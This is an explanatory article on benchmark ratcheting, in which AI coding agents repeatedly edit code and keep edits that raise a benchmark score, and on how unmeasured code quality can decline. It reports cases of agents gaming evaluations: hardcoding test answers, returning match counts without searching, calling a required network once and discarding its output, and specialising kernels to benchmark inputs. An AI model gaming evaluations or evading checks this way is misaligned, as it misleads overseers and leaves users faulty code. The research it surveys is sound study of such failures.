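# Benchmark ratcheting in automated code optimisation and its effect on unmeasured code quality

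## How an agent optimises code against a benchmark, and what the benchmark leaves out

Benchmark ratcheting is a way of improving a computer program by editing it repeatedly and keeping only the edits that raise its score on a benchmark. The benchmark is a fixed set of workloads and a procedure that turns the program's performance on them into a number. Programmers have long worked this way by hand. Since early 2026, many have given the job to an optimising agent, which is an AI coding agent (a language model that can read and edit files and run commands) told to make a program faster or cut its memory use.

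Such agents find real speed-ups, some in code that people had already tuned for years. The same procedure can also lower code quality, meaning how easily a person or another agent can read, check and safely change the code. This definition excludes speed and passing tests, so a program can get faster and pass every test while becoming harder to work on.

### The loop

A person supplies the program, a benchmark script, some written instructions and usually a test suite, which runs the program on known inputs and compares the results with the right answers. The agent then works alone:

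```
best = benchmark(program)
repeat until someone stops the loop:
    read the code and the log, and propose one edit
    apply the edit
    if any test fails:
        revert the edit; log "failed"
    else:
        score = benchmark(program)
        if score is better than best:
            keep the edit; best = score; log "kept"
        else:
            revert the edit; log "discarded"
```

The loop keeps an edit only if it meets the acceptance rule, which in this version requires that the tests pass and the score improve. Reverting takes almost no effort because version-control software such as git stores a snapshot of each kept version. The log is needed because a language model can take in only so much text at once. When a long session exceeds that limit, the agent can read the log to see which ideas it has already tried.

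The loop keeps an edit only if it beats the best score so far, so the recorded score cannot fall. Properties outside this acceptance rule, such as readability, have no such guarantee. Each kept edit can make the code more or less readable, and the loop doesn't record which.

*autoresearch*, a repository that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published in March 2026, gave this pattern the form that others have copied. In it, an agent tries to improve the training of a small language model. Three files matter. The first prepares the data and contains the evaluation code, and the agent must not change it. The second, `train.py`, holds the model and its training procedure, and is the only file the agent edits. The third, `program.md`, contains the human's instructions in plain English. Each experiment trains the model for five minutes of clock time, whatever the agent has changed, and is judged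 on a single number, validation bits per byte, which is the average number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of text outside its training data. Lower is better, because a model that predicts the text better needs fewer bits. Because the unit is the byte, scores stay comparable even if the agent changes the model's vocabulary. The loop runs about 12 experiments an hour, or about 100 overnight.

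According to charleslow's notes on the code in *karpathy/autoresearch*, the agent commits a change to git if the result improves and resets the code to its earlier state if the result is worse. After a crash, it attempts a few repairs before giving up.

Karpathy relies only on instructions to keep the evaluator fixed. He marks the file "do not modify" and suggests running the agent with its permission checks off. *TDAD* (2026), which ran a similar loop on a tool that helps coding agents avoid breaking working code, made the evaluation script read-only and verified its checksum. That loop ran unit tests before the benchmark and immediately reverted any edit that failed them. Acceptance rules also vary between designs, and this loop kept some edits that left the score unchanged, to give the agent room to explore. Over 15 iterations it accepted 4 improvements, and the share of programming problems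 solved with the tool's help rose from 12% to 60%, on samples of only 5 to 25 problems.

### From model training to ordinary software

The design does not depend on machine learning. Software Mansion's *Autoresearch*, a short guide for programmers, calls for a goal that a script can express as a number, a robust test suite, and experiments that change one thing at a time. Plenty of software work meets these requirements, and the pattern spread to it within days. The guide dates Karpathy's repository to 6 March 2026. Ecosyste.ms (2026), an index of open-source projects, gives 11 March as the creation date of pi-autoresearch, the tool that did most to bring the loop into everyday programming.

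davebcn87 (2026), in *pi-autoresearch*, packages the loop as an extension for Pi, a coding agent that runs in a terminal. It accepts any target that a command can measure, such as build time, the size of a download or the running time of a test suite. It also changes the order of the checks. The benchmark runs first, and if the user has written a script of correctness checks, that script runs afterwards and a failure blocks the edit. The script is optional. Without it, the number decides.

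Open Skill Index's *Pi-autoresearch autoresearch-create* reproduces the tool's instructions to the agent, which include the rule "Primary metric is king." The agent is to keep an edit if the primary metric improved and discard it otherwise. Secondary metrics "rarely affect this", although the agent is also told to be wary of ugly complexity for a tiny gain.

Timing the same program twice seldom gives the same figure, so a loop can also keep an edit that only looked faster by chance. To help detect this, pi-autoresearch computes a confidence score by dividing the best improvement so far by the median absolute deviation of the session's measurements (the typical distance of a run from the median). If a typical run lies 2 milliseconds from the median and the best edit saved 5 milliseconds, the score is 2.5. The tool treats an improvement as probably real if it scores 2 or more, but the agent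 can ignore a low score. The program may therefore get slower if the noise is large enough, even though the recorded benchmark score cannot fall.

David Cortés, who wrote pi-autoresearch, works at the commerce-software company Shopify, which has published his account of the first run. He wanted to shorten the build of Polaris, the company's library of interface components, which took 19.1 seconds. His first version of the loop kept changes that made the build faster and discarded those that crashed it or made it slower. The agent found that the build for visual tests compiled the whole library before handing it to another tool that compiled it again from source, and that one conversion step processed all 580 component files when only 105 needed it. The build became 65% faster. The agent also tried what Cortés calls "ugly hacks", such as removing a lot of files. These also made the build faster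 and so met the acceptance rule, and Cortés had to discard them himself.

Shopify staff now post their results in an internal channel, including unit tests that run 300 times faster, and Shopify's chief executive, Tobias Lütke, used the tool on the company's template engine, Liquid. Outside Shopify, the pattern became known as "the Karpathy Loop", a name Fortune (2026) traces to the analyst Janakiram MSV. By September, a similar approach had appeared in scientific computing. *Goal-Persistent Coding Agents as Scientific Performance Engineers* (2026) describes agents that make a scientific program faster, subject to correctness tests.

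### A faster function that is harder to read

A benchmark measures how long the program takes on the chosen workloads, and tests check its output on the chosen inputs. Neither assesses how the code is written. The Python function below converts a time of day, such as 09:05:00, into seconds.

```python
def seconds(stamp):
    hours, minutes, secs = stamp.split(b":")
    return int(hours) * 3600 + int(minutes) * 60 + int(secs)
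```

An optimising agent might replace it with this:

```python
def seconds(s):
    if len(s) == 8:
        return ((s[0] * 10 + s[1]) * 3600 + (s[3] * 10 + s[4]) * 60
                + s[6] * 10 + s[7] - 1933008)
    h, m, x = s.split(b":")
    return int(h) * 3600 + int(m) * 60 + int(x)
```

Computers store the character 0 as the number 48, 1 as 49, and so on. The new version does arithmetic on those codes, which avoids splitting the text and converting the three pieces to numbers. Each pair of digits comes out too large by 48 × 10 + 48 = 528, so the constant at the end, 528 × (3600 + 60 + 1) = 1,933,008, removes the excess. The two functions agree on every valid time of day.

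Anyone who reads the second function without that explanation has to work it out. To support fractions of a second, a programmer has to change two formulas instead of one. The functions also treat malformed input differently. Given 12:3x:00, the first stops with an error, while the second returns 49,320 seconds, which is 13:42. Both functions will pass a test suite that contains only valid times, so this difference is easy to miss.

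The example is invented, but the technique is common. Willison (2026) lists similar edits from the Liquid work, including replacing a pattern-matching scanner with a plain byte search and adding a table of ready-made strings for small integers. Making code faster does not always make it harder to read. An edit that removes needless work, as in the Polaris build, can leave code both faster and shorter.

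### Putting a number on code quality

If code quality had a reliable score, an optimisation loop could include it. There are many candidates. *Ghost Echoes Revealed* (Borg, Ezzouhri and Tornhill, 2024) cites a review that counted almost 300 code metrics in papers from 2010 to 2015.

Cyclomatic complexity, which Thomas McCabe introduced in 1976, is one of the most common code metrics. It counts the linearly independent paths through a piece of code, which for a simple function equals the number of decision points plus one. The first version of `seconds` has no decisions and scores 1, and the second has a single `if` and scores 2. The score rises, as it should, but only because of the `if`, which is the easiest line in the function to understand. The obscure constant 1933008 adds nothing to the count. If the agent then deleted the `if` and the two fallback lines, the score would return to 1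 even though the constant would still be there.

*Measuring What Matters in the Age of AI* (2026) states that cyclomatic complexity indicates structural complexity but is "not a validated measure of actual maintainability". The evidence is mixed. *Early Career Developers' Perceptions of Code Understandability. A Study of Complexity Metrics* (2023) found a moderate correlation, with developers rating the more complex code as harder to understand. But *An Empirical Validation of Cognitive Complexity* (2020) describes an earlier experiment with professional developers that tried 121 metrics, including cyclomatic complexity, and concluded that none could accurately represent understandability.

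The Maintainability Index combines several counts into one score. Paul Oman and Jack Hagemeister proposed it in the early 1990s and calibrated it on large projects at Hewlett-Packard. In 2011 Microsoft put a simplified version into its Visual Studio programming tool:

MI = max(0, (171 − 5.2 ln *V* − 0.23 *C* − 16.2 ln *L*) × 100/171)

Here *C* is cyclomatic complexity, *L* is the number of lines, and *V* is the Halstead volume, which is the total number of operators and operands in the code multiplied by the base-2 logarithm of how many distinct ones there are. Microsoft colours a score of 20 or more green. One extra branch lowers the score by about 0.13 points, and doubling the number of lines lowers it by about 6.6. An agent would therefore gain about 6.6 points by fitting the same operations onto half as many lines. *Benefits of Applying Software Design Patterns to Backend Rust Applications*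 (2026) cites a case study in which the index predicted maintainability poorly and simple measures of size did better.

CodeHealth is a commercial metric from the Swedish company CodeScene. *Code for Machines, Not Just Humans* (2026) describes how it scores each file from 1 to 10 based on the number and severity of its "code smells", which are recognised signs of trouble such as duplicated code or deeply nested logic. For Python, the software looks for 25 code smells. A file that scores 9 or above counts as healthy, one from 4 up to 9 gets a warning, and one below 4 gets an alert.

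Borg and his co-authors tested these scores against human ratings of 304 Java files from five open-source projects. For each file, they took the majority view of at least three professional developers as the truth. The AUC column below gives the chance that a measure ranks a randomly chosen maintainable file above a randomly chosen unmaintainable one; guessing would give 0.5.

| Measure, and when it raises an alarm | AUC | Alarms that were right | Hard-to-maintain files caught |
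|---|---|---|---|
| CodeHealth below 9 | 0.95 | 89% | 77% |
| More than 275 lines | 0.95 | 87% | 71% |
| Maintainability Index below 20 | 0.89 | 64% | 55% |

All three beat the average individual expert, who scored 0.83. The experts disagreed substantially on 17% of the files, and a single developer's rating matched the consensus only 70% of the time. Counting lines, in the middle row, did about as well as CodeHealth, even though the study was by CodeScene's founder, its head of research and a former intern. Developers dislike long files, so the scores may largely be measuring length. An optimising agent often rewrites a few lines inside a file, and a test that sorts whole files into good and bad doesn't show whether a score would detect such a change.

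Automated scores match human ratings less closely on shorter pieces of code. *Back to the Future* (Wang and Barr, 2026) presents a readability model and evaluates it on 1,100 samples with human ratings. The model's scores correlated with the ratings at about 0.63 (1 would be perfect agreement in ranking), compared with roughly 0.54 for the best earlier model. The paper also includes a function that an agent optimising for speed could have produced. It is very compact and finds the day of the week using a table of month offsets hidden in a string. All five developers who rated it gave it the lowest mark, 1 out of 5, but four established readability models placed it between the 74th and 92nd percentiles for readability.

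Wang and Barr's model did better at comparing two versions of the same code. They damaged production code in 13 controlled ways, and the model scored the damaged version lower in 93.8% of cases in Java and 87.6% in Python. A large language model did slightly better when asked directly. An optimisation loop has both versions at every step, so comparison is the more useful ability here. However, real performance edits are messier than deliberate damage of one kind at a time.

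### Gaming, overfitting and unmeasured loss

People who distrust a benchmark result often say the agent "overfitted", and they use the word for three failures that need different remedies.

In benchmark gaming, the agent exploits the way the benchmark measures performance, and the program gets a score for work it does not do. In *The benchmarkpocalypse*, Dan Luu describes catching an agent-built text-search engine that returned a count of matches without looking at the text. The remedy is to inspect the measurement and fix it.

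When an optimisation overfits, the score accurately shows that the program runs the benchmark's workloads faster, but the gain does not carry over to other workloads. Tuning to benchmarks in this way is older than AI. Luu recalls that Sun, the workstation maker, found a way to speed up 179.art, one program in the SPECfp2000 suite, by a factor of 12. A holdout benchmark, a set of workloads that the loop never uses for selection, will expose an overfitted gain.

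Overfitting and gaming can overlap. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues, 2026) tested the loop on a program that identifies Quran verses in transcripts of recitation, using a read-only script to measure its error. In each of three runs, OpenAI's agent, Codex, wrote between 19 and 41 verse numbers into its solution, largely as answers to particular test recordings. Its average error was 0.007, against 0.078 for Anthropic's Claude Code, which memorised none. The scoring was accurate, as in overfitting, but the program was looking up answers it was supposed to work out, as in gaming. The researchers then repeated the runs with a held-out test set, told both agents about it, stopped showing them the expected answers and isolated the runs from one another. The memorisation stopped, but because all four changes were made together, the experiment doesn't show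 which of them was responsible.

Unmeasured loss differs from both because the gain in the score is real and carries over to new workloads, but the code gets worse in some way that neither the benchmark nor the tests detect. The second version of `seconds` is an example. It would be faster on any new collection of ordinary timestamps, so it would pass a holdout benchmark, and an auditor looking for cheats in the measurement would find none. The loss appears when somebody has to read or change the function, or when a malformed timestamp arrives and the program carries on with the wrong time.

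## Why selecting on speed alone can lower code quality

Code quality can decline over a ratcheting run even if no single edit does much harm. The loop keeps or discards each edit without measuring code quality, so quality declines if the kept edits make the code slightly harder to read on average. A small statistical model shows what determines the size of that decline.

### A model of kept edits

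Suppose each edit the agent proposes changes the program's speed by *g* and its code quality by *q*, where positive values are improvements. The loop does not measure *q* and keeps the edit if *g* is above zero and the tests pass.

Across all proposed edits, let *q* have mean μ and standard deviation σ, and let ρ be the correlation between *g* and *q*. Assume that *g* and *q* are jointly normal (each follows a bell curve, and any relation between them is a straight line plus noise), that *g* averages zero, and that passing the tests gives no further information about *q*. Then *q* splits into three parts:

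*q* = μ + ρσ*z* + *e*

Here *z* is *g* divided by its own standard deviation, and *e* is the part of *q* that has nothing to do with speed, which averages zero. Keeping only the edits with *g* above zero leaves μ and the average of *e* unchanged, but it changes the average of *z*. Over all edits *z* averages zero, while over the positive half of a bell curve it averages √(2/π), or about 0.80. So the average change in quality per kept edit is

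E[*q* | *g* > 0] = μ + 0.80ρσ

The first term is the drift that would occur if the loop kept edits at random. The second is what selection on speed adds.

With illustrative, unmeasured values of μ = −0.1, σ = 1 and ρ = −0.3, the average kept edit changes quality by −0.1 − 0.24 = −0.34. Over 90 kept edits, the total change is about −31, where one unit is the standard deviation of a single edit's effect. With ρ = 0, the total would be −9, so selection on speed causes about 70% of the loss, even though a correlation of −0.3 is weak. A run of 90 edits is plausible, since *Shopify/liquid* (Willison, 2026) describes a pull request for Shopify's Liquid with 93 commits from around 120 experiments.

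Individual runs would vary around these averages. If the edits are independent, the total change in quality after 90 edits has a standard deviation of about 9. With ρ = 0, roughly one run in six would end with better code than it started with, and with ρ = −0.3 fewer than one in a thousand would. A run that ends with worse code is poor evidence that speed and clarity conflict, because slightly careless editing alone would produce that result in about five runs out of six.

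The factor of 0.80 assumes that half of all proposed edits make the program faster. If fewer do, the kept edits are further from the average proposed edit in their effect on speed, so the same correlation lowers code quality more per kept edit.

| Proposed edits that raise the score | Factor in place of 0.80 | Average change in quality per kept edit | Total after 90 kept edits |
|---|---|---|---|
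| 75% | 0.42 | −0.23 | −20 |
| 50% | 0.80 | −0.34 | −31 |
| 10% | 1.75 | −0.63 | −56 |

Work by human programmers suggests what sign these numbers might have, though it concerns energy use, not speed. In *Do Energy-oriented Changes Hinder Maintainability?*, Cruz, Abreu and colleagues (2019) collected 539 commits in which developers of open-source Android apps had tried to save battery power. They scored each app before and after the change with a commercial code-analysis service, and did the same for randomly chosen commits from the same projects. In general, the energy commits significantly reduced maintainability. In one firewall app, a power-saving mode required duplicated code and extra Android version checks. But a power-saving mode is a new feature, and new features usually add code, so an edit that only makes existing code faster may do less harm.

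### The speed-clarity frontier

The second term in the formula can also be positive. With ρ = +0.3 and the same μ, the average kept edit improves quality by 0.14, even though nobody is measuring quality. This happens when edits that save time also tend to simplify the program.

Deleting needless work often does both, as in the Polaris build. So can a better algorithm. This function checks whether a list contains the same item twice:

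```python
def has_duplicate(items):
    for i in range(len(items)):
        for j in range(i + 1, len(items)):
            if items[i] == items[j]:
                return True
    return False
```

On a list of 10,000 different items, it makes 49,995,000 comparisons. The next version puts the items into a set, which drops repeats, and checks whether any have disappeared:

```python
def has_duplicate(items):
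    return len(set(items)) < len(items)
```

It only has to add 10,000 items to the set. It is also easier to read, but it doesn't work for items that Python can't store in a set, such as lists.

Among all possible versions of a program that do the same job, a version lies on the speed-clarity frontier if every faster version is less clear and every clearer version is slower. Edits can improve both speed and clarity until the program reaches the frontier, where any further gain in speed makes the code less clear.

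Many programs run much more slowly than they could. mliezun (2026) used an agent to speed up the interpreter for Grotsky, a home-made programming language. An integration test that had taken 146 seconds finished in under 5, and processor time fell by a factor of 39. mliezun attributed this to how poorly the original interpreter was written. A program with that much waste leaves plenty of room for edits that speed it up without making it harder to understand.

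### Why the conflict tends to appear late

A run usually starts below the frontier and moves towards it, and early edits can remove waste. As the waste runs out, more of the remaining gains come from special cases, duplicated fast paths and assumptions about the data, so ρ falls and may turn negative. Fewer proposals also succeed at this stage, which raises the factor in the table above.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved a general version of this in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021). In their model, a person values several attributes of the world but tells a machine to improve only some of them. The attributes compete for a limited resource, and each has a minimum value. If the optimisation converges, every attribute the person left out ends at its minimum.

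The person may still gain for a while. In one example, four attributes have equal value and their squares can add up to no more than 100. The total is highest, at 20, when each attribute is 5. A machine that optimises only two of the attributes lowers the other two to their minimum. If that minimum is zero, the chosen two reach about 7.1 each, for a total of 14.1. If the machine starts from a state where its two chosen attributes are low, the total first rises and then falls.

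The proof describes where optimisation eventually ends up, and it assumes that every attribute uses up the shared resource. For code, that assumption is reasonable at the frontier but not below it, where removing waste can increase speed without making anything else worse. A person who stops the loop early may never reach the point where further speed gains lower quality.

The constraints determine how far an unscored quality can fall. Smith, in *Autoresearch, Claude and Constrained Optimization*, asked an agent to write a file compressor and scored it on file size alone. The only speed requirement was a limit of 300 seconds for compressing or decompressing a file. Smith later judged the limit far too loose, because anything under it counted as equally good. Tests similarly set a minimum for correctness, at least for the cases they cover, but the basic loop sets no minimum for readability.

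Records of long runs partly support the idea that the kind of edit changes over time. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) analysed 121 runs of evolutionary coding agents, which keep a collection of candidate programs and have language models modify the promising ones. The tasks were mathematical constructions and programming-contest problems, scored on the quality of the answer, not speed. The researchers took 15 programs from partway through runs and used a standard tuning algorithm to adjust only their numerical constants. In 13 cases, this matched or beat the best score of the whole run. On the mathematical tasks, then, much of the later work could have been replaced by tuning the constants in an earlier program.

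The best program in a typical mathematical run also became about a third longer and gained 70% more numerical constants. Programs for the contest problems started large and stayed about the same size, so growth is not inevitable. Length and the number of constants are only rough signs of how hard code is to read, since a well-named constant may not make it harder.

Large structural gains can remain late in a run. In *Auto-Optim*, Somov (2026) describes how the video company HeyGen set an agent to speed up a video decoder. The agent cut the running time from 14.47 to 6.64 seconds and then got stuck, adjusting compiler settings for gains of a fraction of a percent. The staff added a rule that after two gains of less than 1%, the agent should stop tuning and restructure whatever took the most time. A few experiments later, the agent rewrote the decoder's caching so that the compiler could process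 a whole block at once, which cut the time to 4.82 seconds in a single step. The earlier plateau was due to the kinds of edits the agent had been trying.

### Why the loop cannot take a step back

The acceptance rule is greedy, meaning it judges each edit by its immediate effect on the score. Programmers call this kind of search hill climbing. It will reach a version of the code that no single edit can improve, but that version may still score poorly, and reaching a better one may require first accepting an edit that lowers the score.

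Suppose a program takes 200 milliseconds, and a cleaner design would take 120 when it first works and 80 after some tuning. If the agent proposes the new design at the start, the loop accepts it. But if the loop has already tuned the old design down to 100 milliseconds, the new one is 20 milliseconds slower, so the loop reverts it before it can be tuned to 80. Each special case that speeds up the old design makes it harder for a replacement to be faster on its first attempt.

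The same rule discards a clean-up that makes the code much clearer but leaves its speed unchanged, unless timing noise makes it look faster. It also accepts an edit that saves a millisecond, even if the edit makes the code much harder to understand.

How much this matters depends on the size of the edits. The rule is applied only to the finished edit, so an agent that makes the whole change at once, including the tuning, can avoid having the slow stage measured, which is roughly what happened with HeyGen's decoder. Advice to change one thing at a time makes results easier to interpret, but makes such large edits rarer. In Smith's experiment, the agent chose LZSS, a standard method that replaces repeated passages with references to earlier ones, in its first iteration and extended it in the other nine. LZSS may have been a good choice, but a greedy search that settled on the first workable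 design would produce the same pattern.

Ubirata Online (2026) traces the complaint to an early entry in the issue tracker of Karpathy's repository. Well-known remedies include adding randomness so that the algorithm sometimes accepts a worse step on the way to a better state, as ncase explains in *Parable of the Hill Climber*. In simulated annealing, the chance of accepting a slowdown of Δ is e^(−Δ/*T*), where *T* is a "temperature" that the algorithm lowers as it goes. A slowdown of 20 milliseconds has a 37% chance of acceptance when *T* is 20 milliseconds and a 0.7% chance when *T* is 4 milliseconds.

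Another remedy is to explore several designs in parallel. Karpathy's loop follows a single path, and Fortune reports that he wants future versions to have many agents trying different optimisations at once. Both remedies make it easier to reach a design that is cleaner and faster, but designs are still selected on the score alone, so a clean design has no advantage over an obscure one of the same speed.

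### Pay for the measured task

Economists have studied a similar problem in workplaces. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, modelled an employer whose worker has several duties, some easier to measure than others. Strong pay for the measured duties draws effort away from the rest. A factory that pays by the piece gets more pieces, but workers may let quality slip if it is hard to measure. If inspectors check quality, workers may wear out the machines instead.

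In the simplest version there are two tasks, and only the first can be measured. The worker earns a fixed sum plus a rate α for each unit of measured output. The most efficient rate is

α = (*B*₁ − *B*₂*C*₁₂/*C*₂₂) / (1 + *rv*(*C*₁₁ − *C*₁₂²/*C*₂₂))

*B*₁ and *B*₂ are what a little more effort on each task is worth to the employer. *C*₁₁ and *C*₂₂ describe how quickly each task becomes more burdensome as the worker does more of it. *C*₁₂ describes how much more burdensome one task becomes when the worker does more of the other. In the denominator, *r* is the worker's aversion to risk and *v* is the noise in the measurement, so incentives should be weaker when the measure is noisier.

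Setting *r* to zero leaves only the top line. If extra effort on either task is worth 1 and *C*₁₂/*C*₂₂ is 0.5, the best rate is 0.5, so the employer should pay half of what the measured work is worth. If the ratio is −0.5, because doing one task makes the other easier, the best rate is 1.5. *C*₁₂ has the same role here as ρ has for edits, but with the opposite sign. Rewarding the measured task harms the other task when the two compete and helps it when they support each other.

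It can also be best to offer no incentive. Holmstrom and Milgrom describe a building contractor whose punctuality can be measured but whose attention to detail cannot. If the job is worthless without attention to detail, the efficient contract is a fixed wage with no bonus for finishing on time. They assume that the contractor is content to do a certain amount of work without a bonus and doesn't mind how it is divided between punctuality and detail. Any bonus for punctuality would then lead the contractor to put all of that work into finishing on time.

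In another of their cases, which is closer to software, an employee uses the firm's equipment and nobody can measure how its value changes. If output and upkeep both matter enough, the best employment contract again pays a fixed wage. A codebase is this kind of asset, because its speed is part of its current output and its ease of change affects its later value. Benchmark ratcheting does the opposite of what the theory recommends, because only the measured output affects which edits survive.

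Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, restated the multitask model for AI. Their agent divides a fixed budget of effort among several kinds of quality, guided partly by the evaluation and partly by what its designer wants. They prove that the agent puts no more effort than it should into anything the evaluation leaves out, and usually less. Suppose speed and clarity matter equally, the evaluation covers only speed, and the agent gives equal weight to the evaluation and to the designer's wishes. If each kind of quality grows with the square root of the effort spent on it, the agent spends 80% of its effort on speed and 20% on clarity, although an even split would be best.

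The paper describes such distortion as structurally inevitable. That conclusion depends on the fixed budget, under which any effort put into speed is taken from clarity. But one change can improve both, as the shorter `has_duplicate` function shows.

### How an agent differs from an employee

An employee responds to pay by shifting effort, but the selection model does not require the agent to respond this way. Even an agent that tried equally hard at everything would leave worse code behind if its faster edits happened to be more obscure, because the loop selects edits for speed. Weaker incentives, such as a smaller bonus, would change how an employee spends the day, but they would not help here because halving every benchmark score does not change which edits beat the best so far.

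People also follow unwritten rules when they do a job. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares a robot rewarded for carrying boxes across a room with a person paid to do the same. If a vase is in the way, the robot will knock it over, because breaking the vase doesn't lower its reward. The person will walk around it, knowing they would be blamed or charged for breaking it. A programmer asked to make code faster likewise understands that colleagues will have to read the result.

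Today's coding agents fall somewhere between the robot and the person. They have learned from a lot of human code and commentary, and often write readable code without being reminded. In the model, this raises μ but does not change the acceptance rule, which compares only an edit's score with the best score so far. If a tidy edit and an obscure one are equally correct but only the obscure one beats the best score, the obscure one is kept.

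The other difference is how much human time an optimisation takes. Luu, in *There's no reason for software to be slow anymore*, recalls weighing a 2% speed-up against the days it would take to check that a tricky optimisation worked, and often deciding on that basis whether to go ahead. By Luu's estimate, agents have frequently cut the human time involved by a factor of 1,000 or more, so far more of these optimisations are now worth doing. Luu also quotes the programmer Jamie Brandon, who had Claude continue his attempt at a performance test and found that it used some tricks he would never have tried without weeks to spend on the problem. The time required used to keep many small, obscure optimisations out of ordinary programs, whether or not anyone was thinking about readability. Agents could also clean up the code with little human time, but they will not be directed to do so by a loop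 that scores only speed.

### Goodhart's law and the economists' ratchet

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once policymakers rely on it for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law is broader and holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

Ubirata Online describes a case of benchmark gaming in which an agent was supposed to train a neural network to play the board game Gomoku. The agent replaced the whole system with a conventional search program, which won 99.3% of its games without a network, so the win rate no longer measured what the researcher wanted to know. When the researcher added a check that the network was running, the agent called the network once, threw away the result and kept using the search program.

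The law fits unmeasured loss less neatly, because a benchmark can remain a good measure of speed while the code gets worse. The inference from speed to quality fails instead. Fast handwritten programs may well tend to be well made too, since a skilled and careful programmer can achieve both. But when a program near the frontier is edited repeatedly, speed and clarity conflict. A reader who takes a high benchmark score as a sign of good engineering is relying on the pattern found in handwritten programs, which no longer holds after a long ratcheting run.

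Benchmark ratcheting is a different problem from the "ratchet effect" in economics. *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives* (Weitzman, 1980) analyses enterprises whose current results help to set their future targets, a nearly universal practice in economic planning. A factory manager who does well this year gets a harder target next year, and so has a reason to hold back. *The Ratchet Effect Re-examined* notes that the same thing happens in capitalist firms, where workplace studies going back to 1931 have documented workers restricting their output. In the experiments in *Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2011), labour market competition nearly eliminated an otherwise substantial ratchet effect.

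Like the economists' ratchet, a benchmark loop raises its target after every success, since the next edit must beat the new best score. But the factory manager holds back output because a harder target will make next year's bonus more difficult to earn, and an optimising agent that follows its instructions has no bonus to protect. The economists' ratchet therefore leads to too little of the measured output, whereas in benchmark ratcheting the measured output keeps improving and the losses occur in aspects of the code that nobody measures.

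## How far the comparison with overfitting in model training holds

Overfitting is a familiar problem in machine learning, where training a model has much the same parts as benchmark ratcheting:

| Model training | Benchmark ratcheting |
|---|---|
| The model | The program |
| A training step | An edit |
| The data used for selection | The benchmark's workloads |
| New data from the intended use (the test distribution) | The workloads the program meets in real use |

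The optimisation loop is more like choosing a model's settings, such as its size, than like ordinary training. An ordinary training step uses calculus to find which small change will reduce the error, while the loop tries an edit and checks the score. Researchers choose settings in a similar way, by training several versions and keeping whichever does best on a validation set. But a validation set usually holds thousands of examples, whereas a speed benchmark may hold three hand-picked workloads.

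If the comparison holds, a benchmark score can mislead because the measurement was lucky or because the program became faster only on the benchmark's own inputs.

### Selecting on noise

Suppose an agent tries 120 edits, none of which changes the program's speed, and the timing error has a standard deviation of 1%. The best of 120 draws from a bell curve is, on average, about 2.6 standard deviations above the mean, so the best recorded score will overstate the program's speed by about 2.6%.

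A loop that accepts every new record would keep about four of these edits, even though none of them makes the program faster. If the baseline counts as the first measurement, the *n*th measurement has a 1/*n* chance of beating all the earlier ones, and 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/121 is about 4.4. The code also keeps whatever effect these edits had on its readability.

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for this effect. If a loop picks the best-scoring of *K* alternative edits, the measured gain exceeds the true gain on average by

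(1 − *h*²) *σ* *κ*

Here *σ* is the standard deviation of the measured gains, and *h*² is the share of their variance that comes from real differences between the edits. The last factor, *κ*, is the expected maximum of *K* draws from a standard normal distribution, which is 1.03 for 4 draws, 1.77 for 16 and about 2.57 for 120. In the example above *h*² is zero, so the whole measured gain is noise. If the true effects of the edits averaged zero and also had a standard deviation of 1%, *σ* would be 1.41% and *h*² would be 0.5. The winner would then appear 3.6% faster but actually be 1.8% faster.

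The remedy is to time the original program and the final one again. The loop chose the final program partly because its timing was lucky. The new timings aren't selected this way, so on average the false 2.6% gain disappears. The original needs new runs too, because its first timing may have been unlucky and the machine may have been busier that day. With ten new runs of each version, the standard error of the difference is about 0.45%, small enough to expose a false gain of 2.6%.

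Hu and Tang tested a version of this on loops in which a language model rewrites its own instructions. With 16 questions for selection, the final scores were 13 to 20 percentage points higher than accuracy on held-out questions. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. Scoring the first and current instructions on 64 unused questions removed the average bias, although individual estimates were still off by about 6 points.

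Re-measuring during the run also prevents a lucky score from becoming the mark that every later edit must beat, which may cause the loop to reject real improvements. *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) describes this problem in a loop that edits an agent's harness, the software that connects a language model to its tools. After one lucky result, the loop rejected eight candidates in a row whose scores were within noise of it. The researchers now re-measure each accepted version before judging the next candidate, so the recorded best score can fall and the loop is no longer a strict ratchet. In another of their runs, three accepted versions first scored 0.316, 0.327 and 0.323, then 0.282, 0.288 and 0.305 when re-measured.

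Noise can account for all of the apparent progress. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (Zeng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) studied loops that rewrite the prompts and written skills of AI agents. The loops judged each version by whether an agent passed or failed a set of tasks, scoring each task once, but an agent may pass a task once and fail it the next time. The recorded gains grew to between 6.9 and 9.0 points. When the researchers scored the same versions again, eight times per task, the changes were between +0.4 and −3.2 points.

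Timing an ordinary program is less noisy and takes far fewer resources to repeat. Zeng and colleagues expect such loops to suffer less, though they did not test any. How much noise matters also depends on the size of the gains. The 65% improvement in the Polaris build is far larger than any plausible timing error, but late in a run, when edits save a fraction of a percent, a single timing with 1% noise is little better than chance at showing whether an edit helped.

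### Specialising to the benchmark's inputs

Repeated timing does not help when a program has really become faster, but only on the benchmark's workloads. Gallego (2026), in *Gaming Without an Attacker*, measured how often this happens. Three leading models, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, optimised GPU kernels (small programs that run on a graphics processor) for 22 tasks from scientific computing and cryptography. The optimisation loop kept a new kernel only if its score on the benchmark configurations improved. Gallego then timed the final kernel on one configuration that the loop had never used.

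The loops produced 53 kernels that were at least 5% faster on the benchmark. Of these, 37 were also faster on the held-out configuration and 16 were not. Some of the failures were large:

| What the agent did | Speed on the benchmark, relative to the original | Speed on the held-out configuration |
|---|---|---|
| Added a fast path for the one parameter value in the benchmark | 8.14× | 0.90× |
| Chose a method that suits evenly spread input values | 6.87× | 1.02× |
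| Added a fast path for certain sizes, with a slow general fallback | 2.95× | 0.23× |
| Rewrote a shared subroutine to use small lookup tables | 2.10× | 0.34× |
| Left a wrong constant in code that the benchmark never ran | 36.5× | Wrong results |

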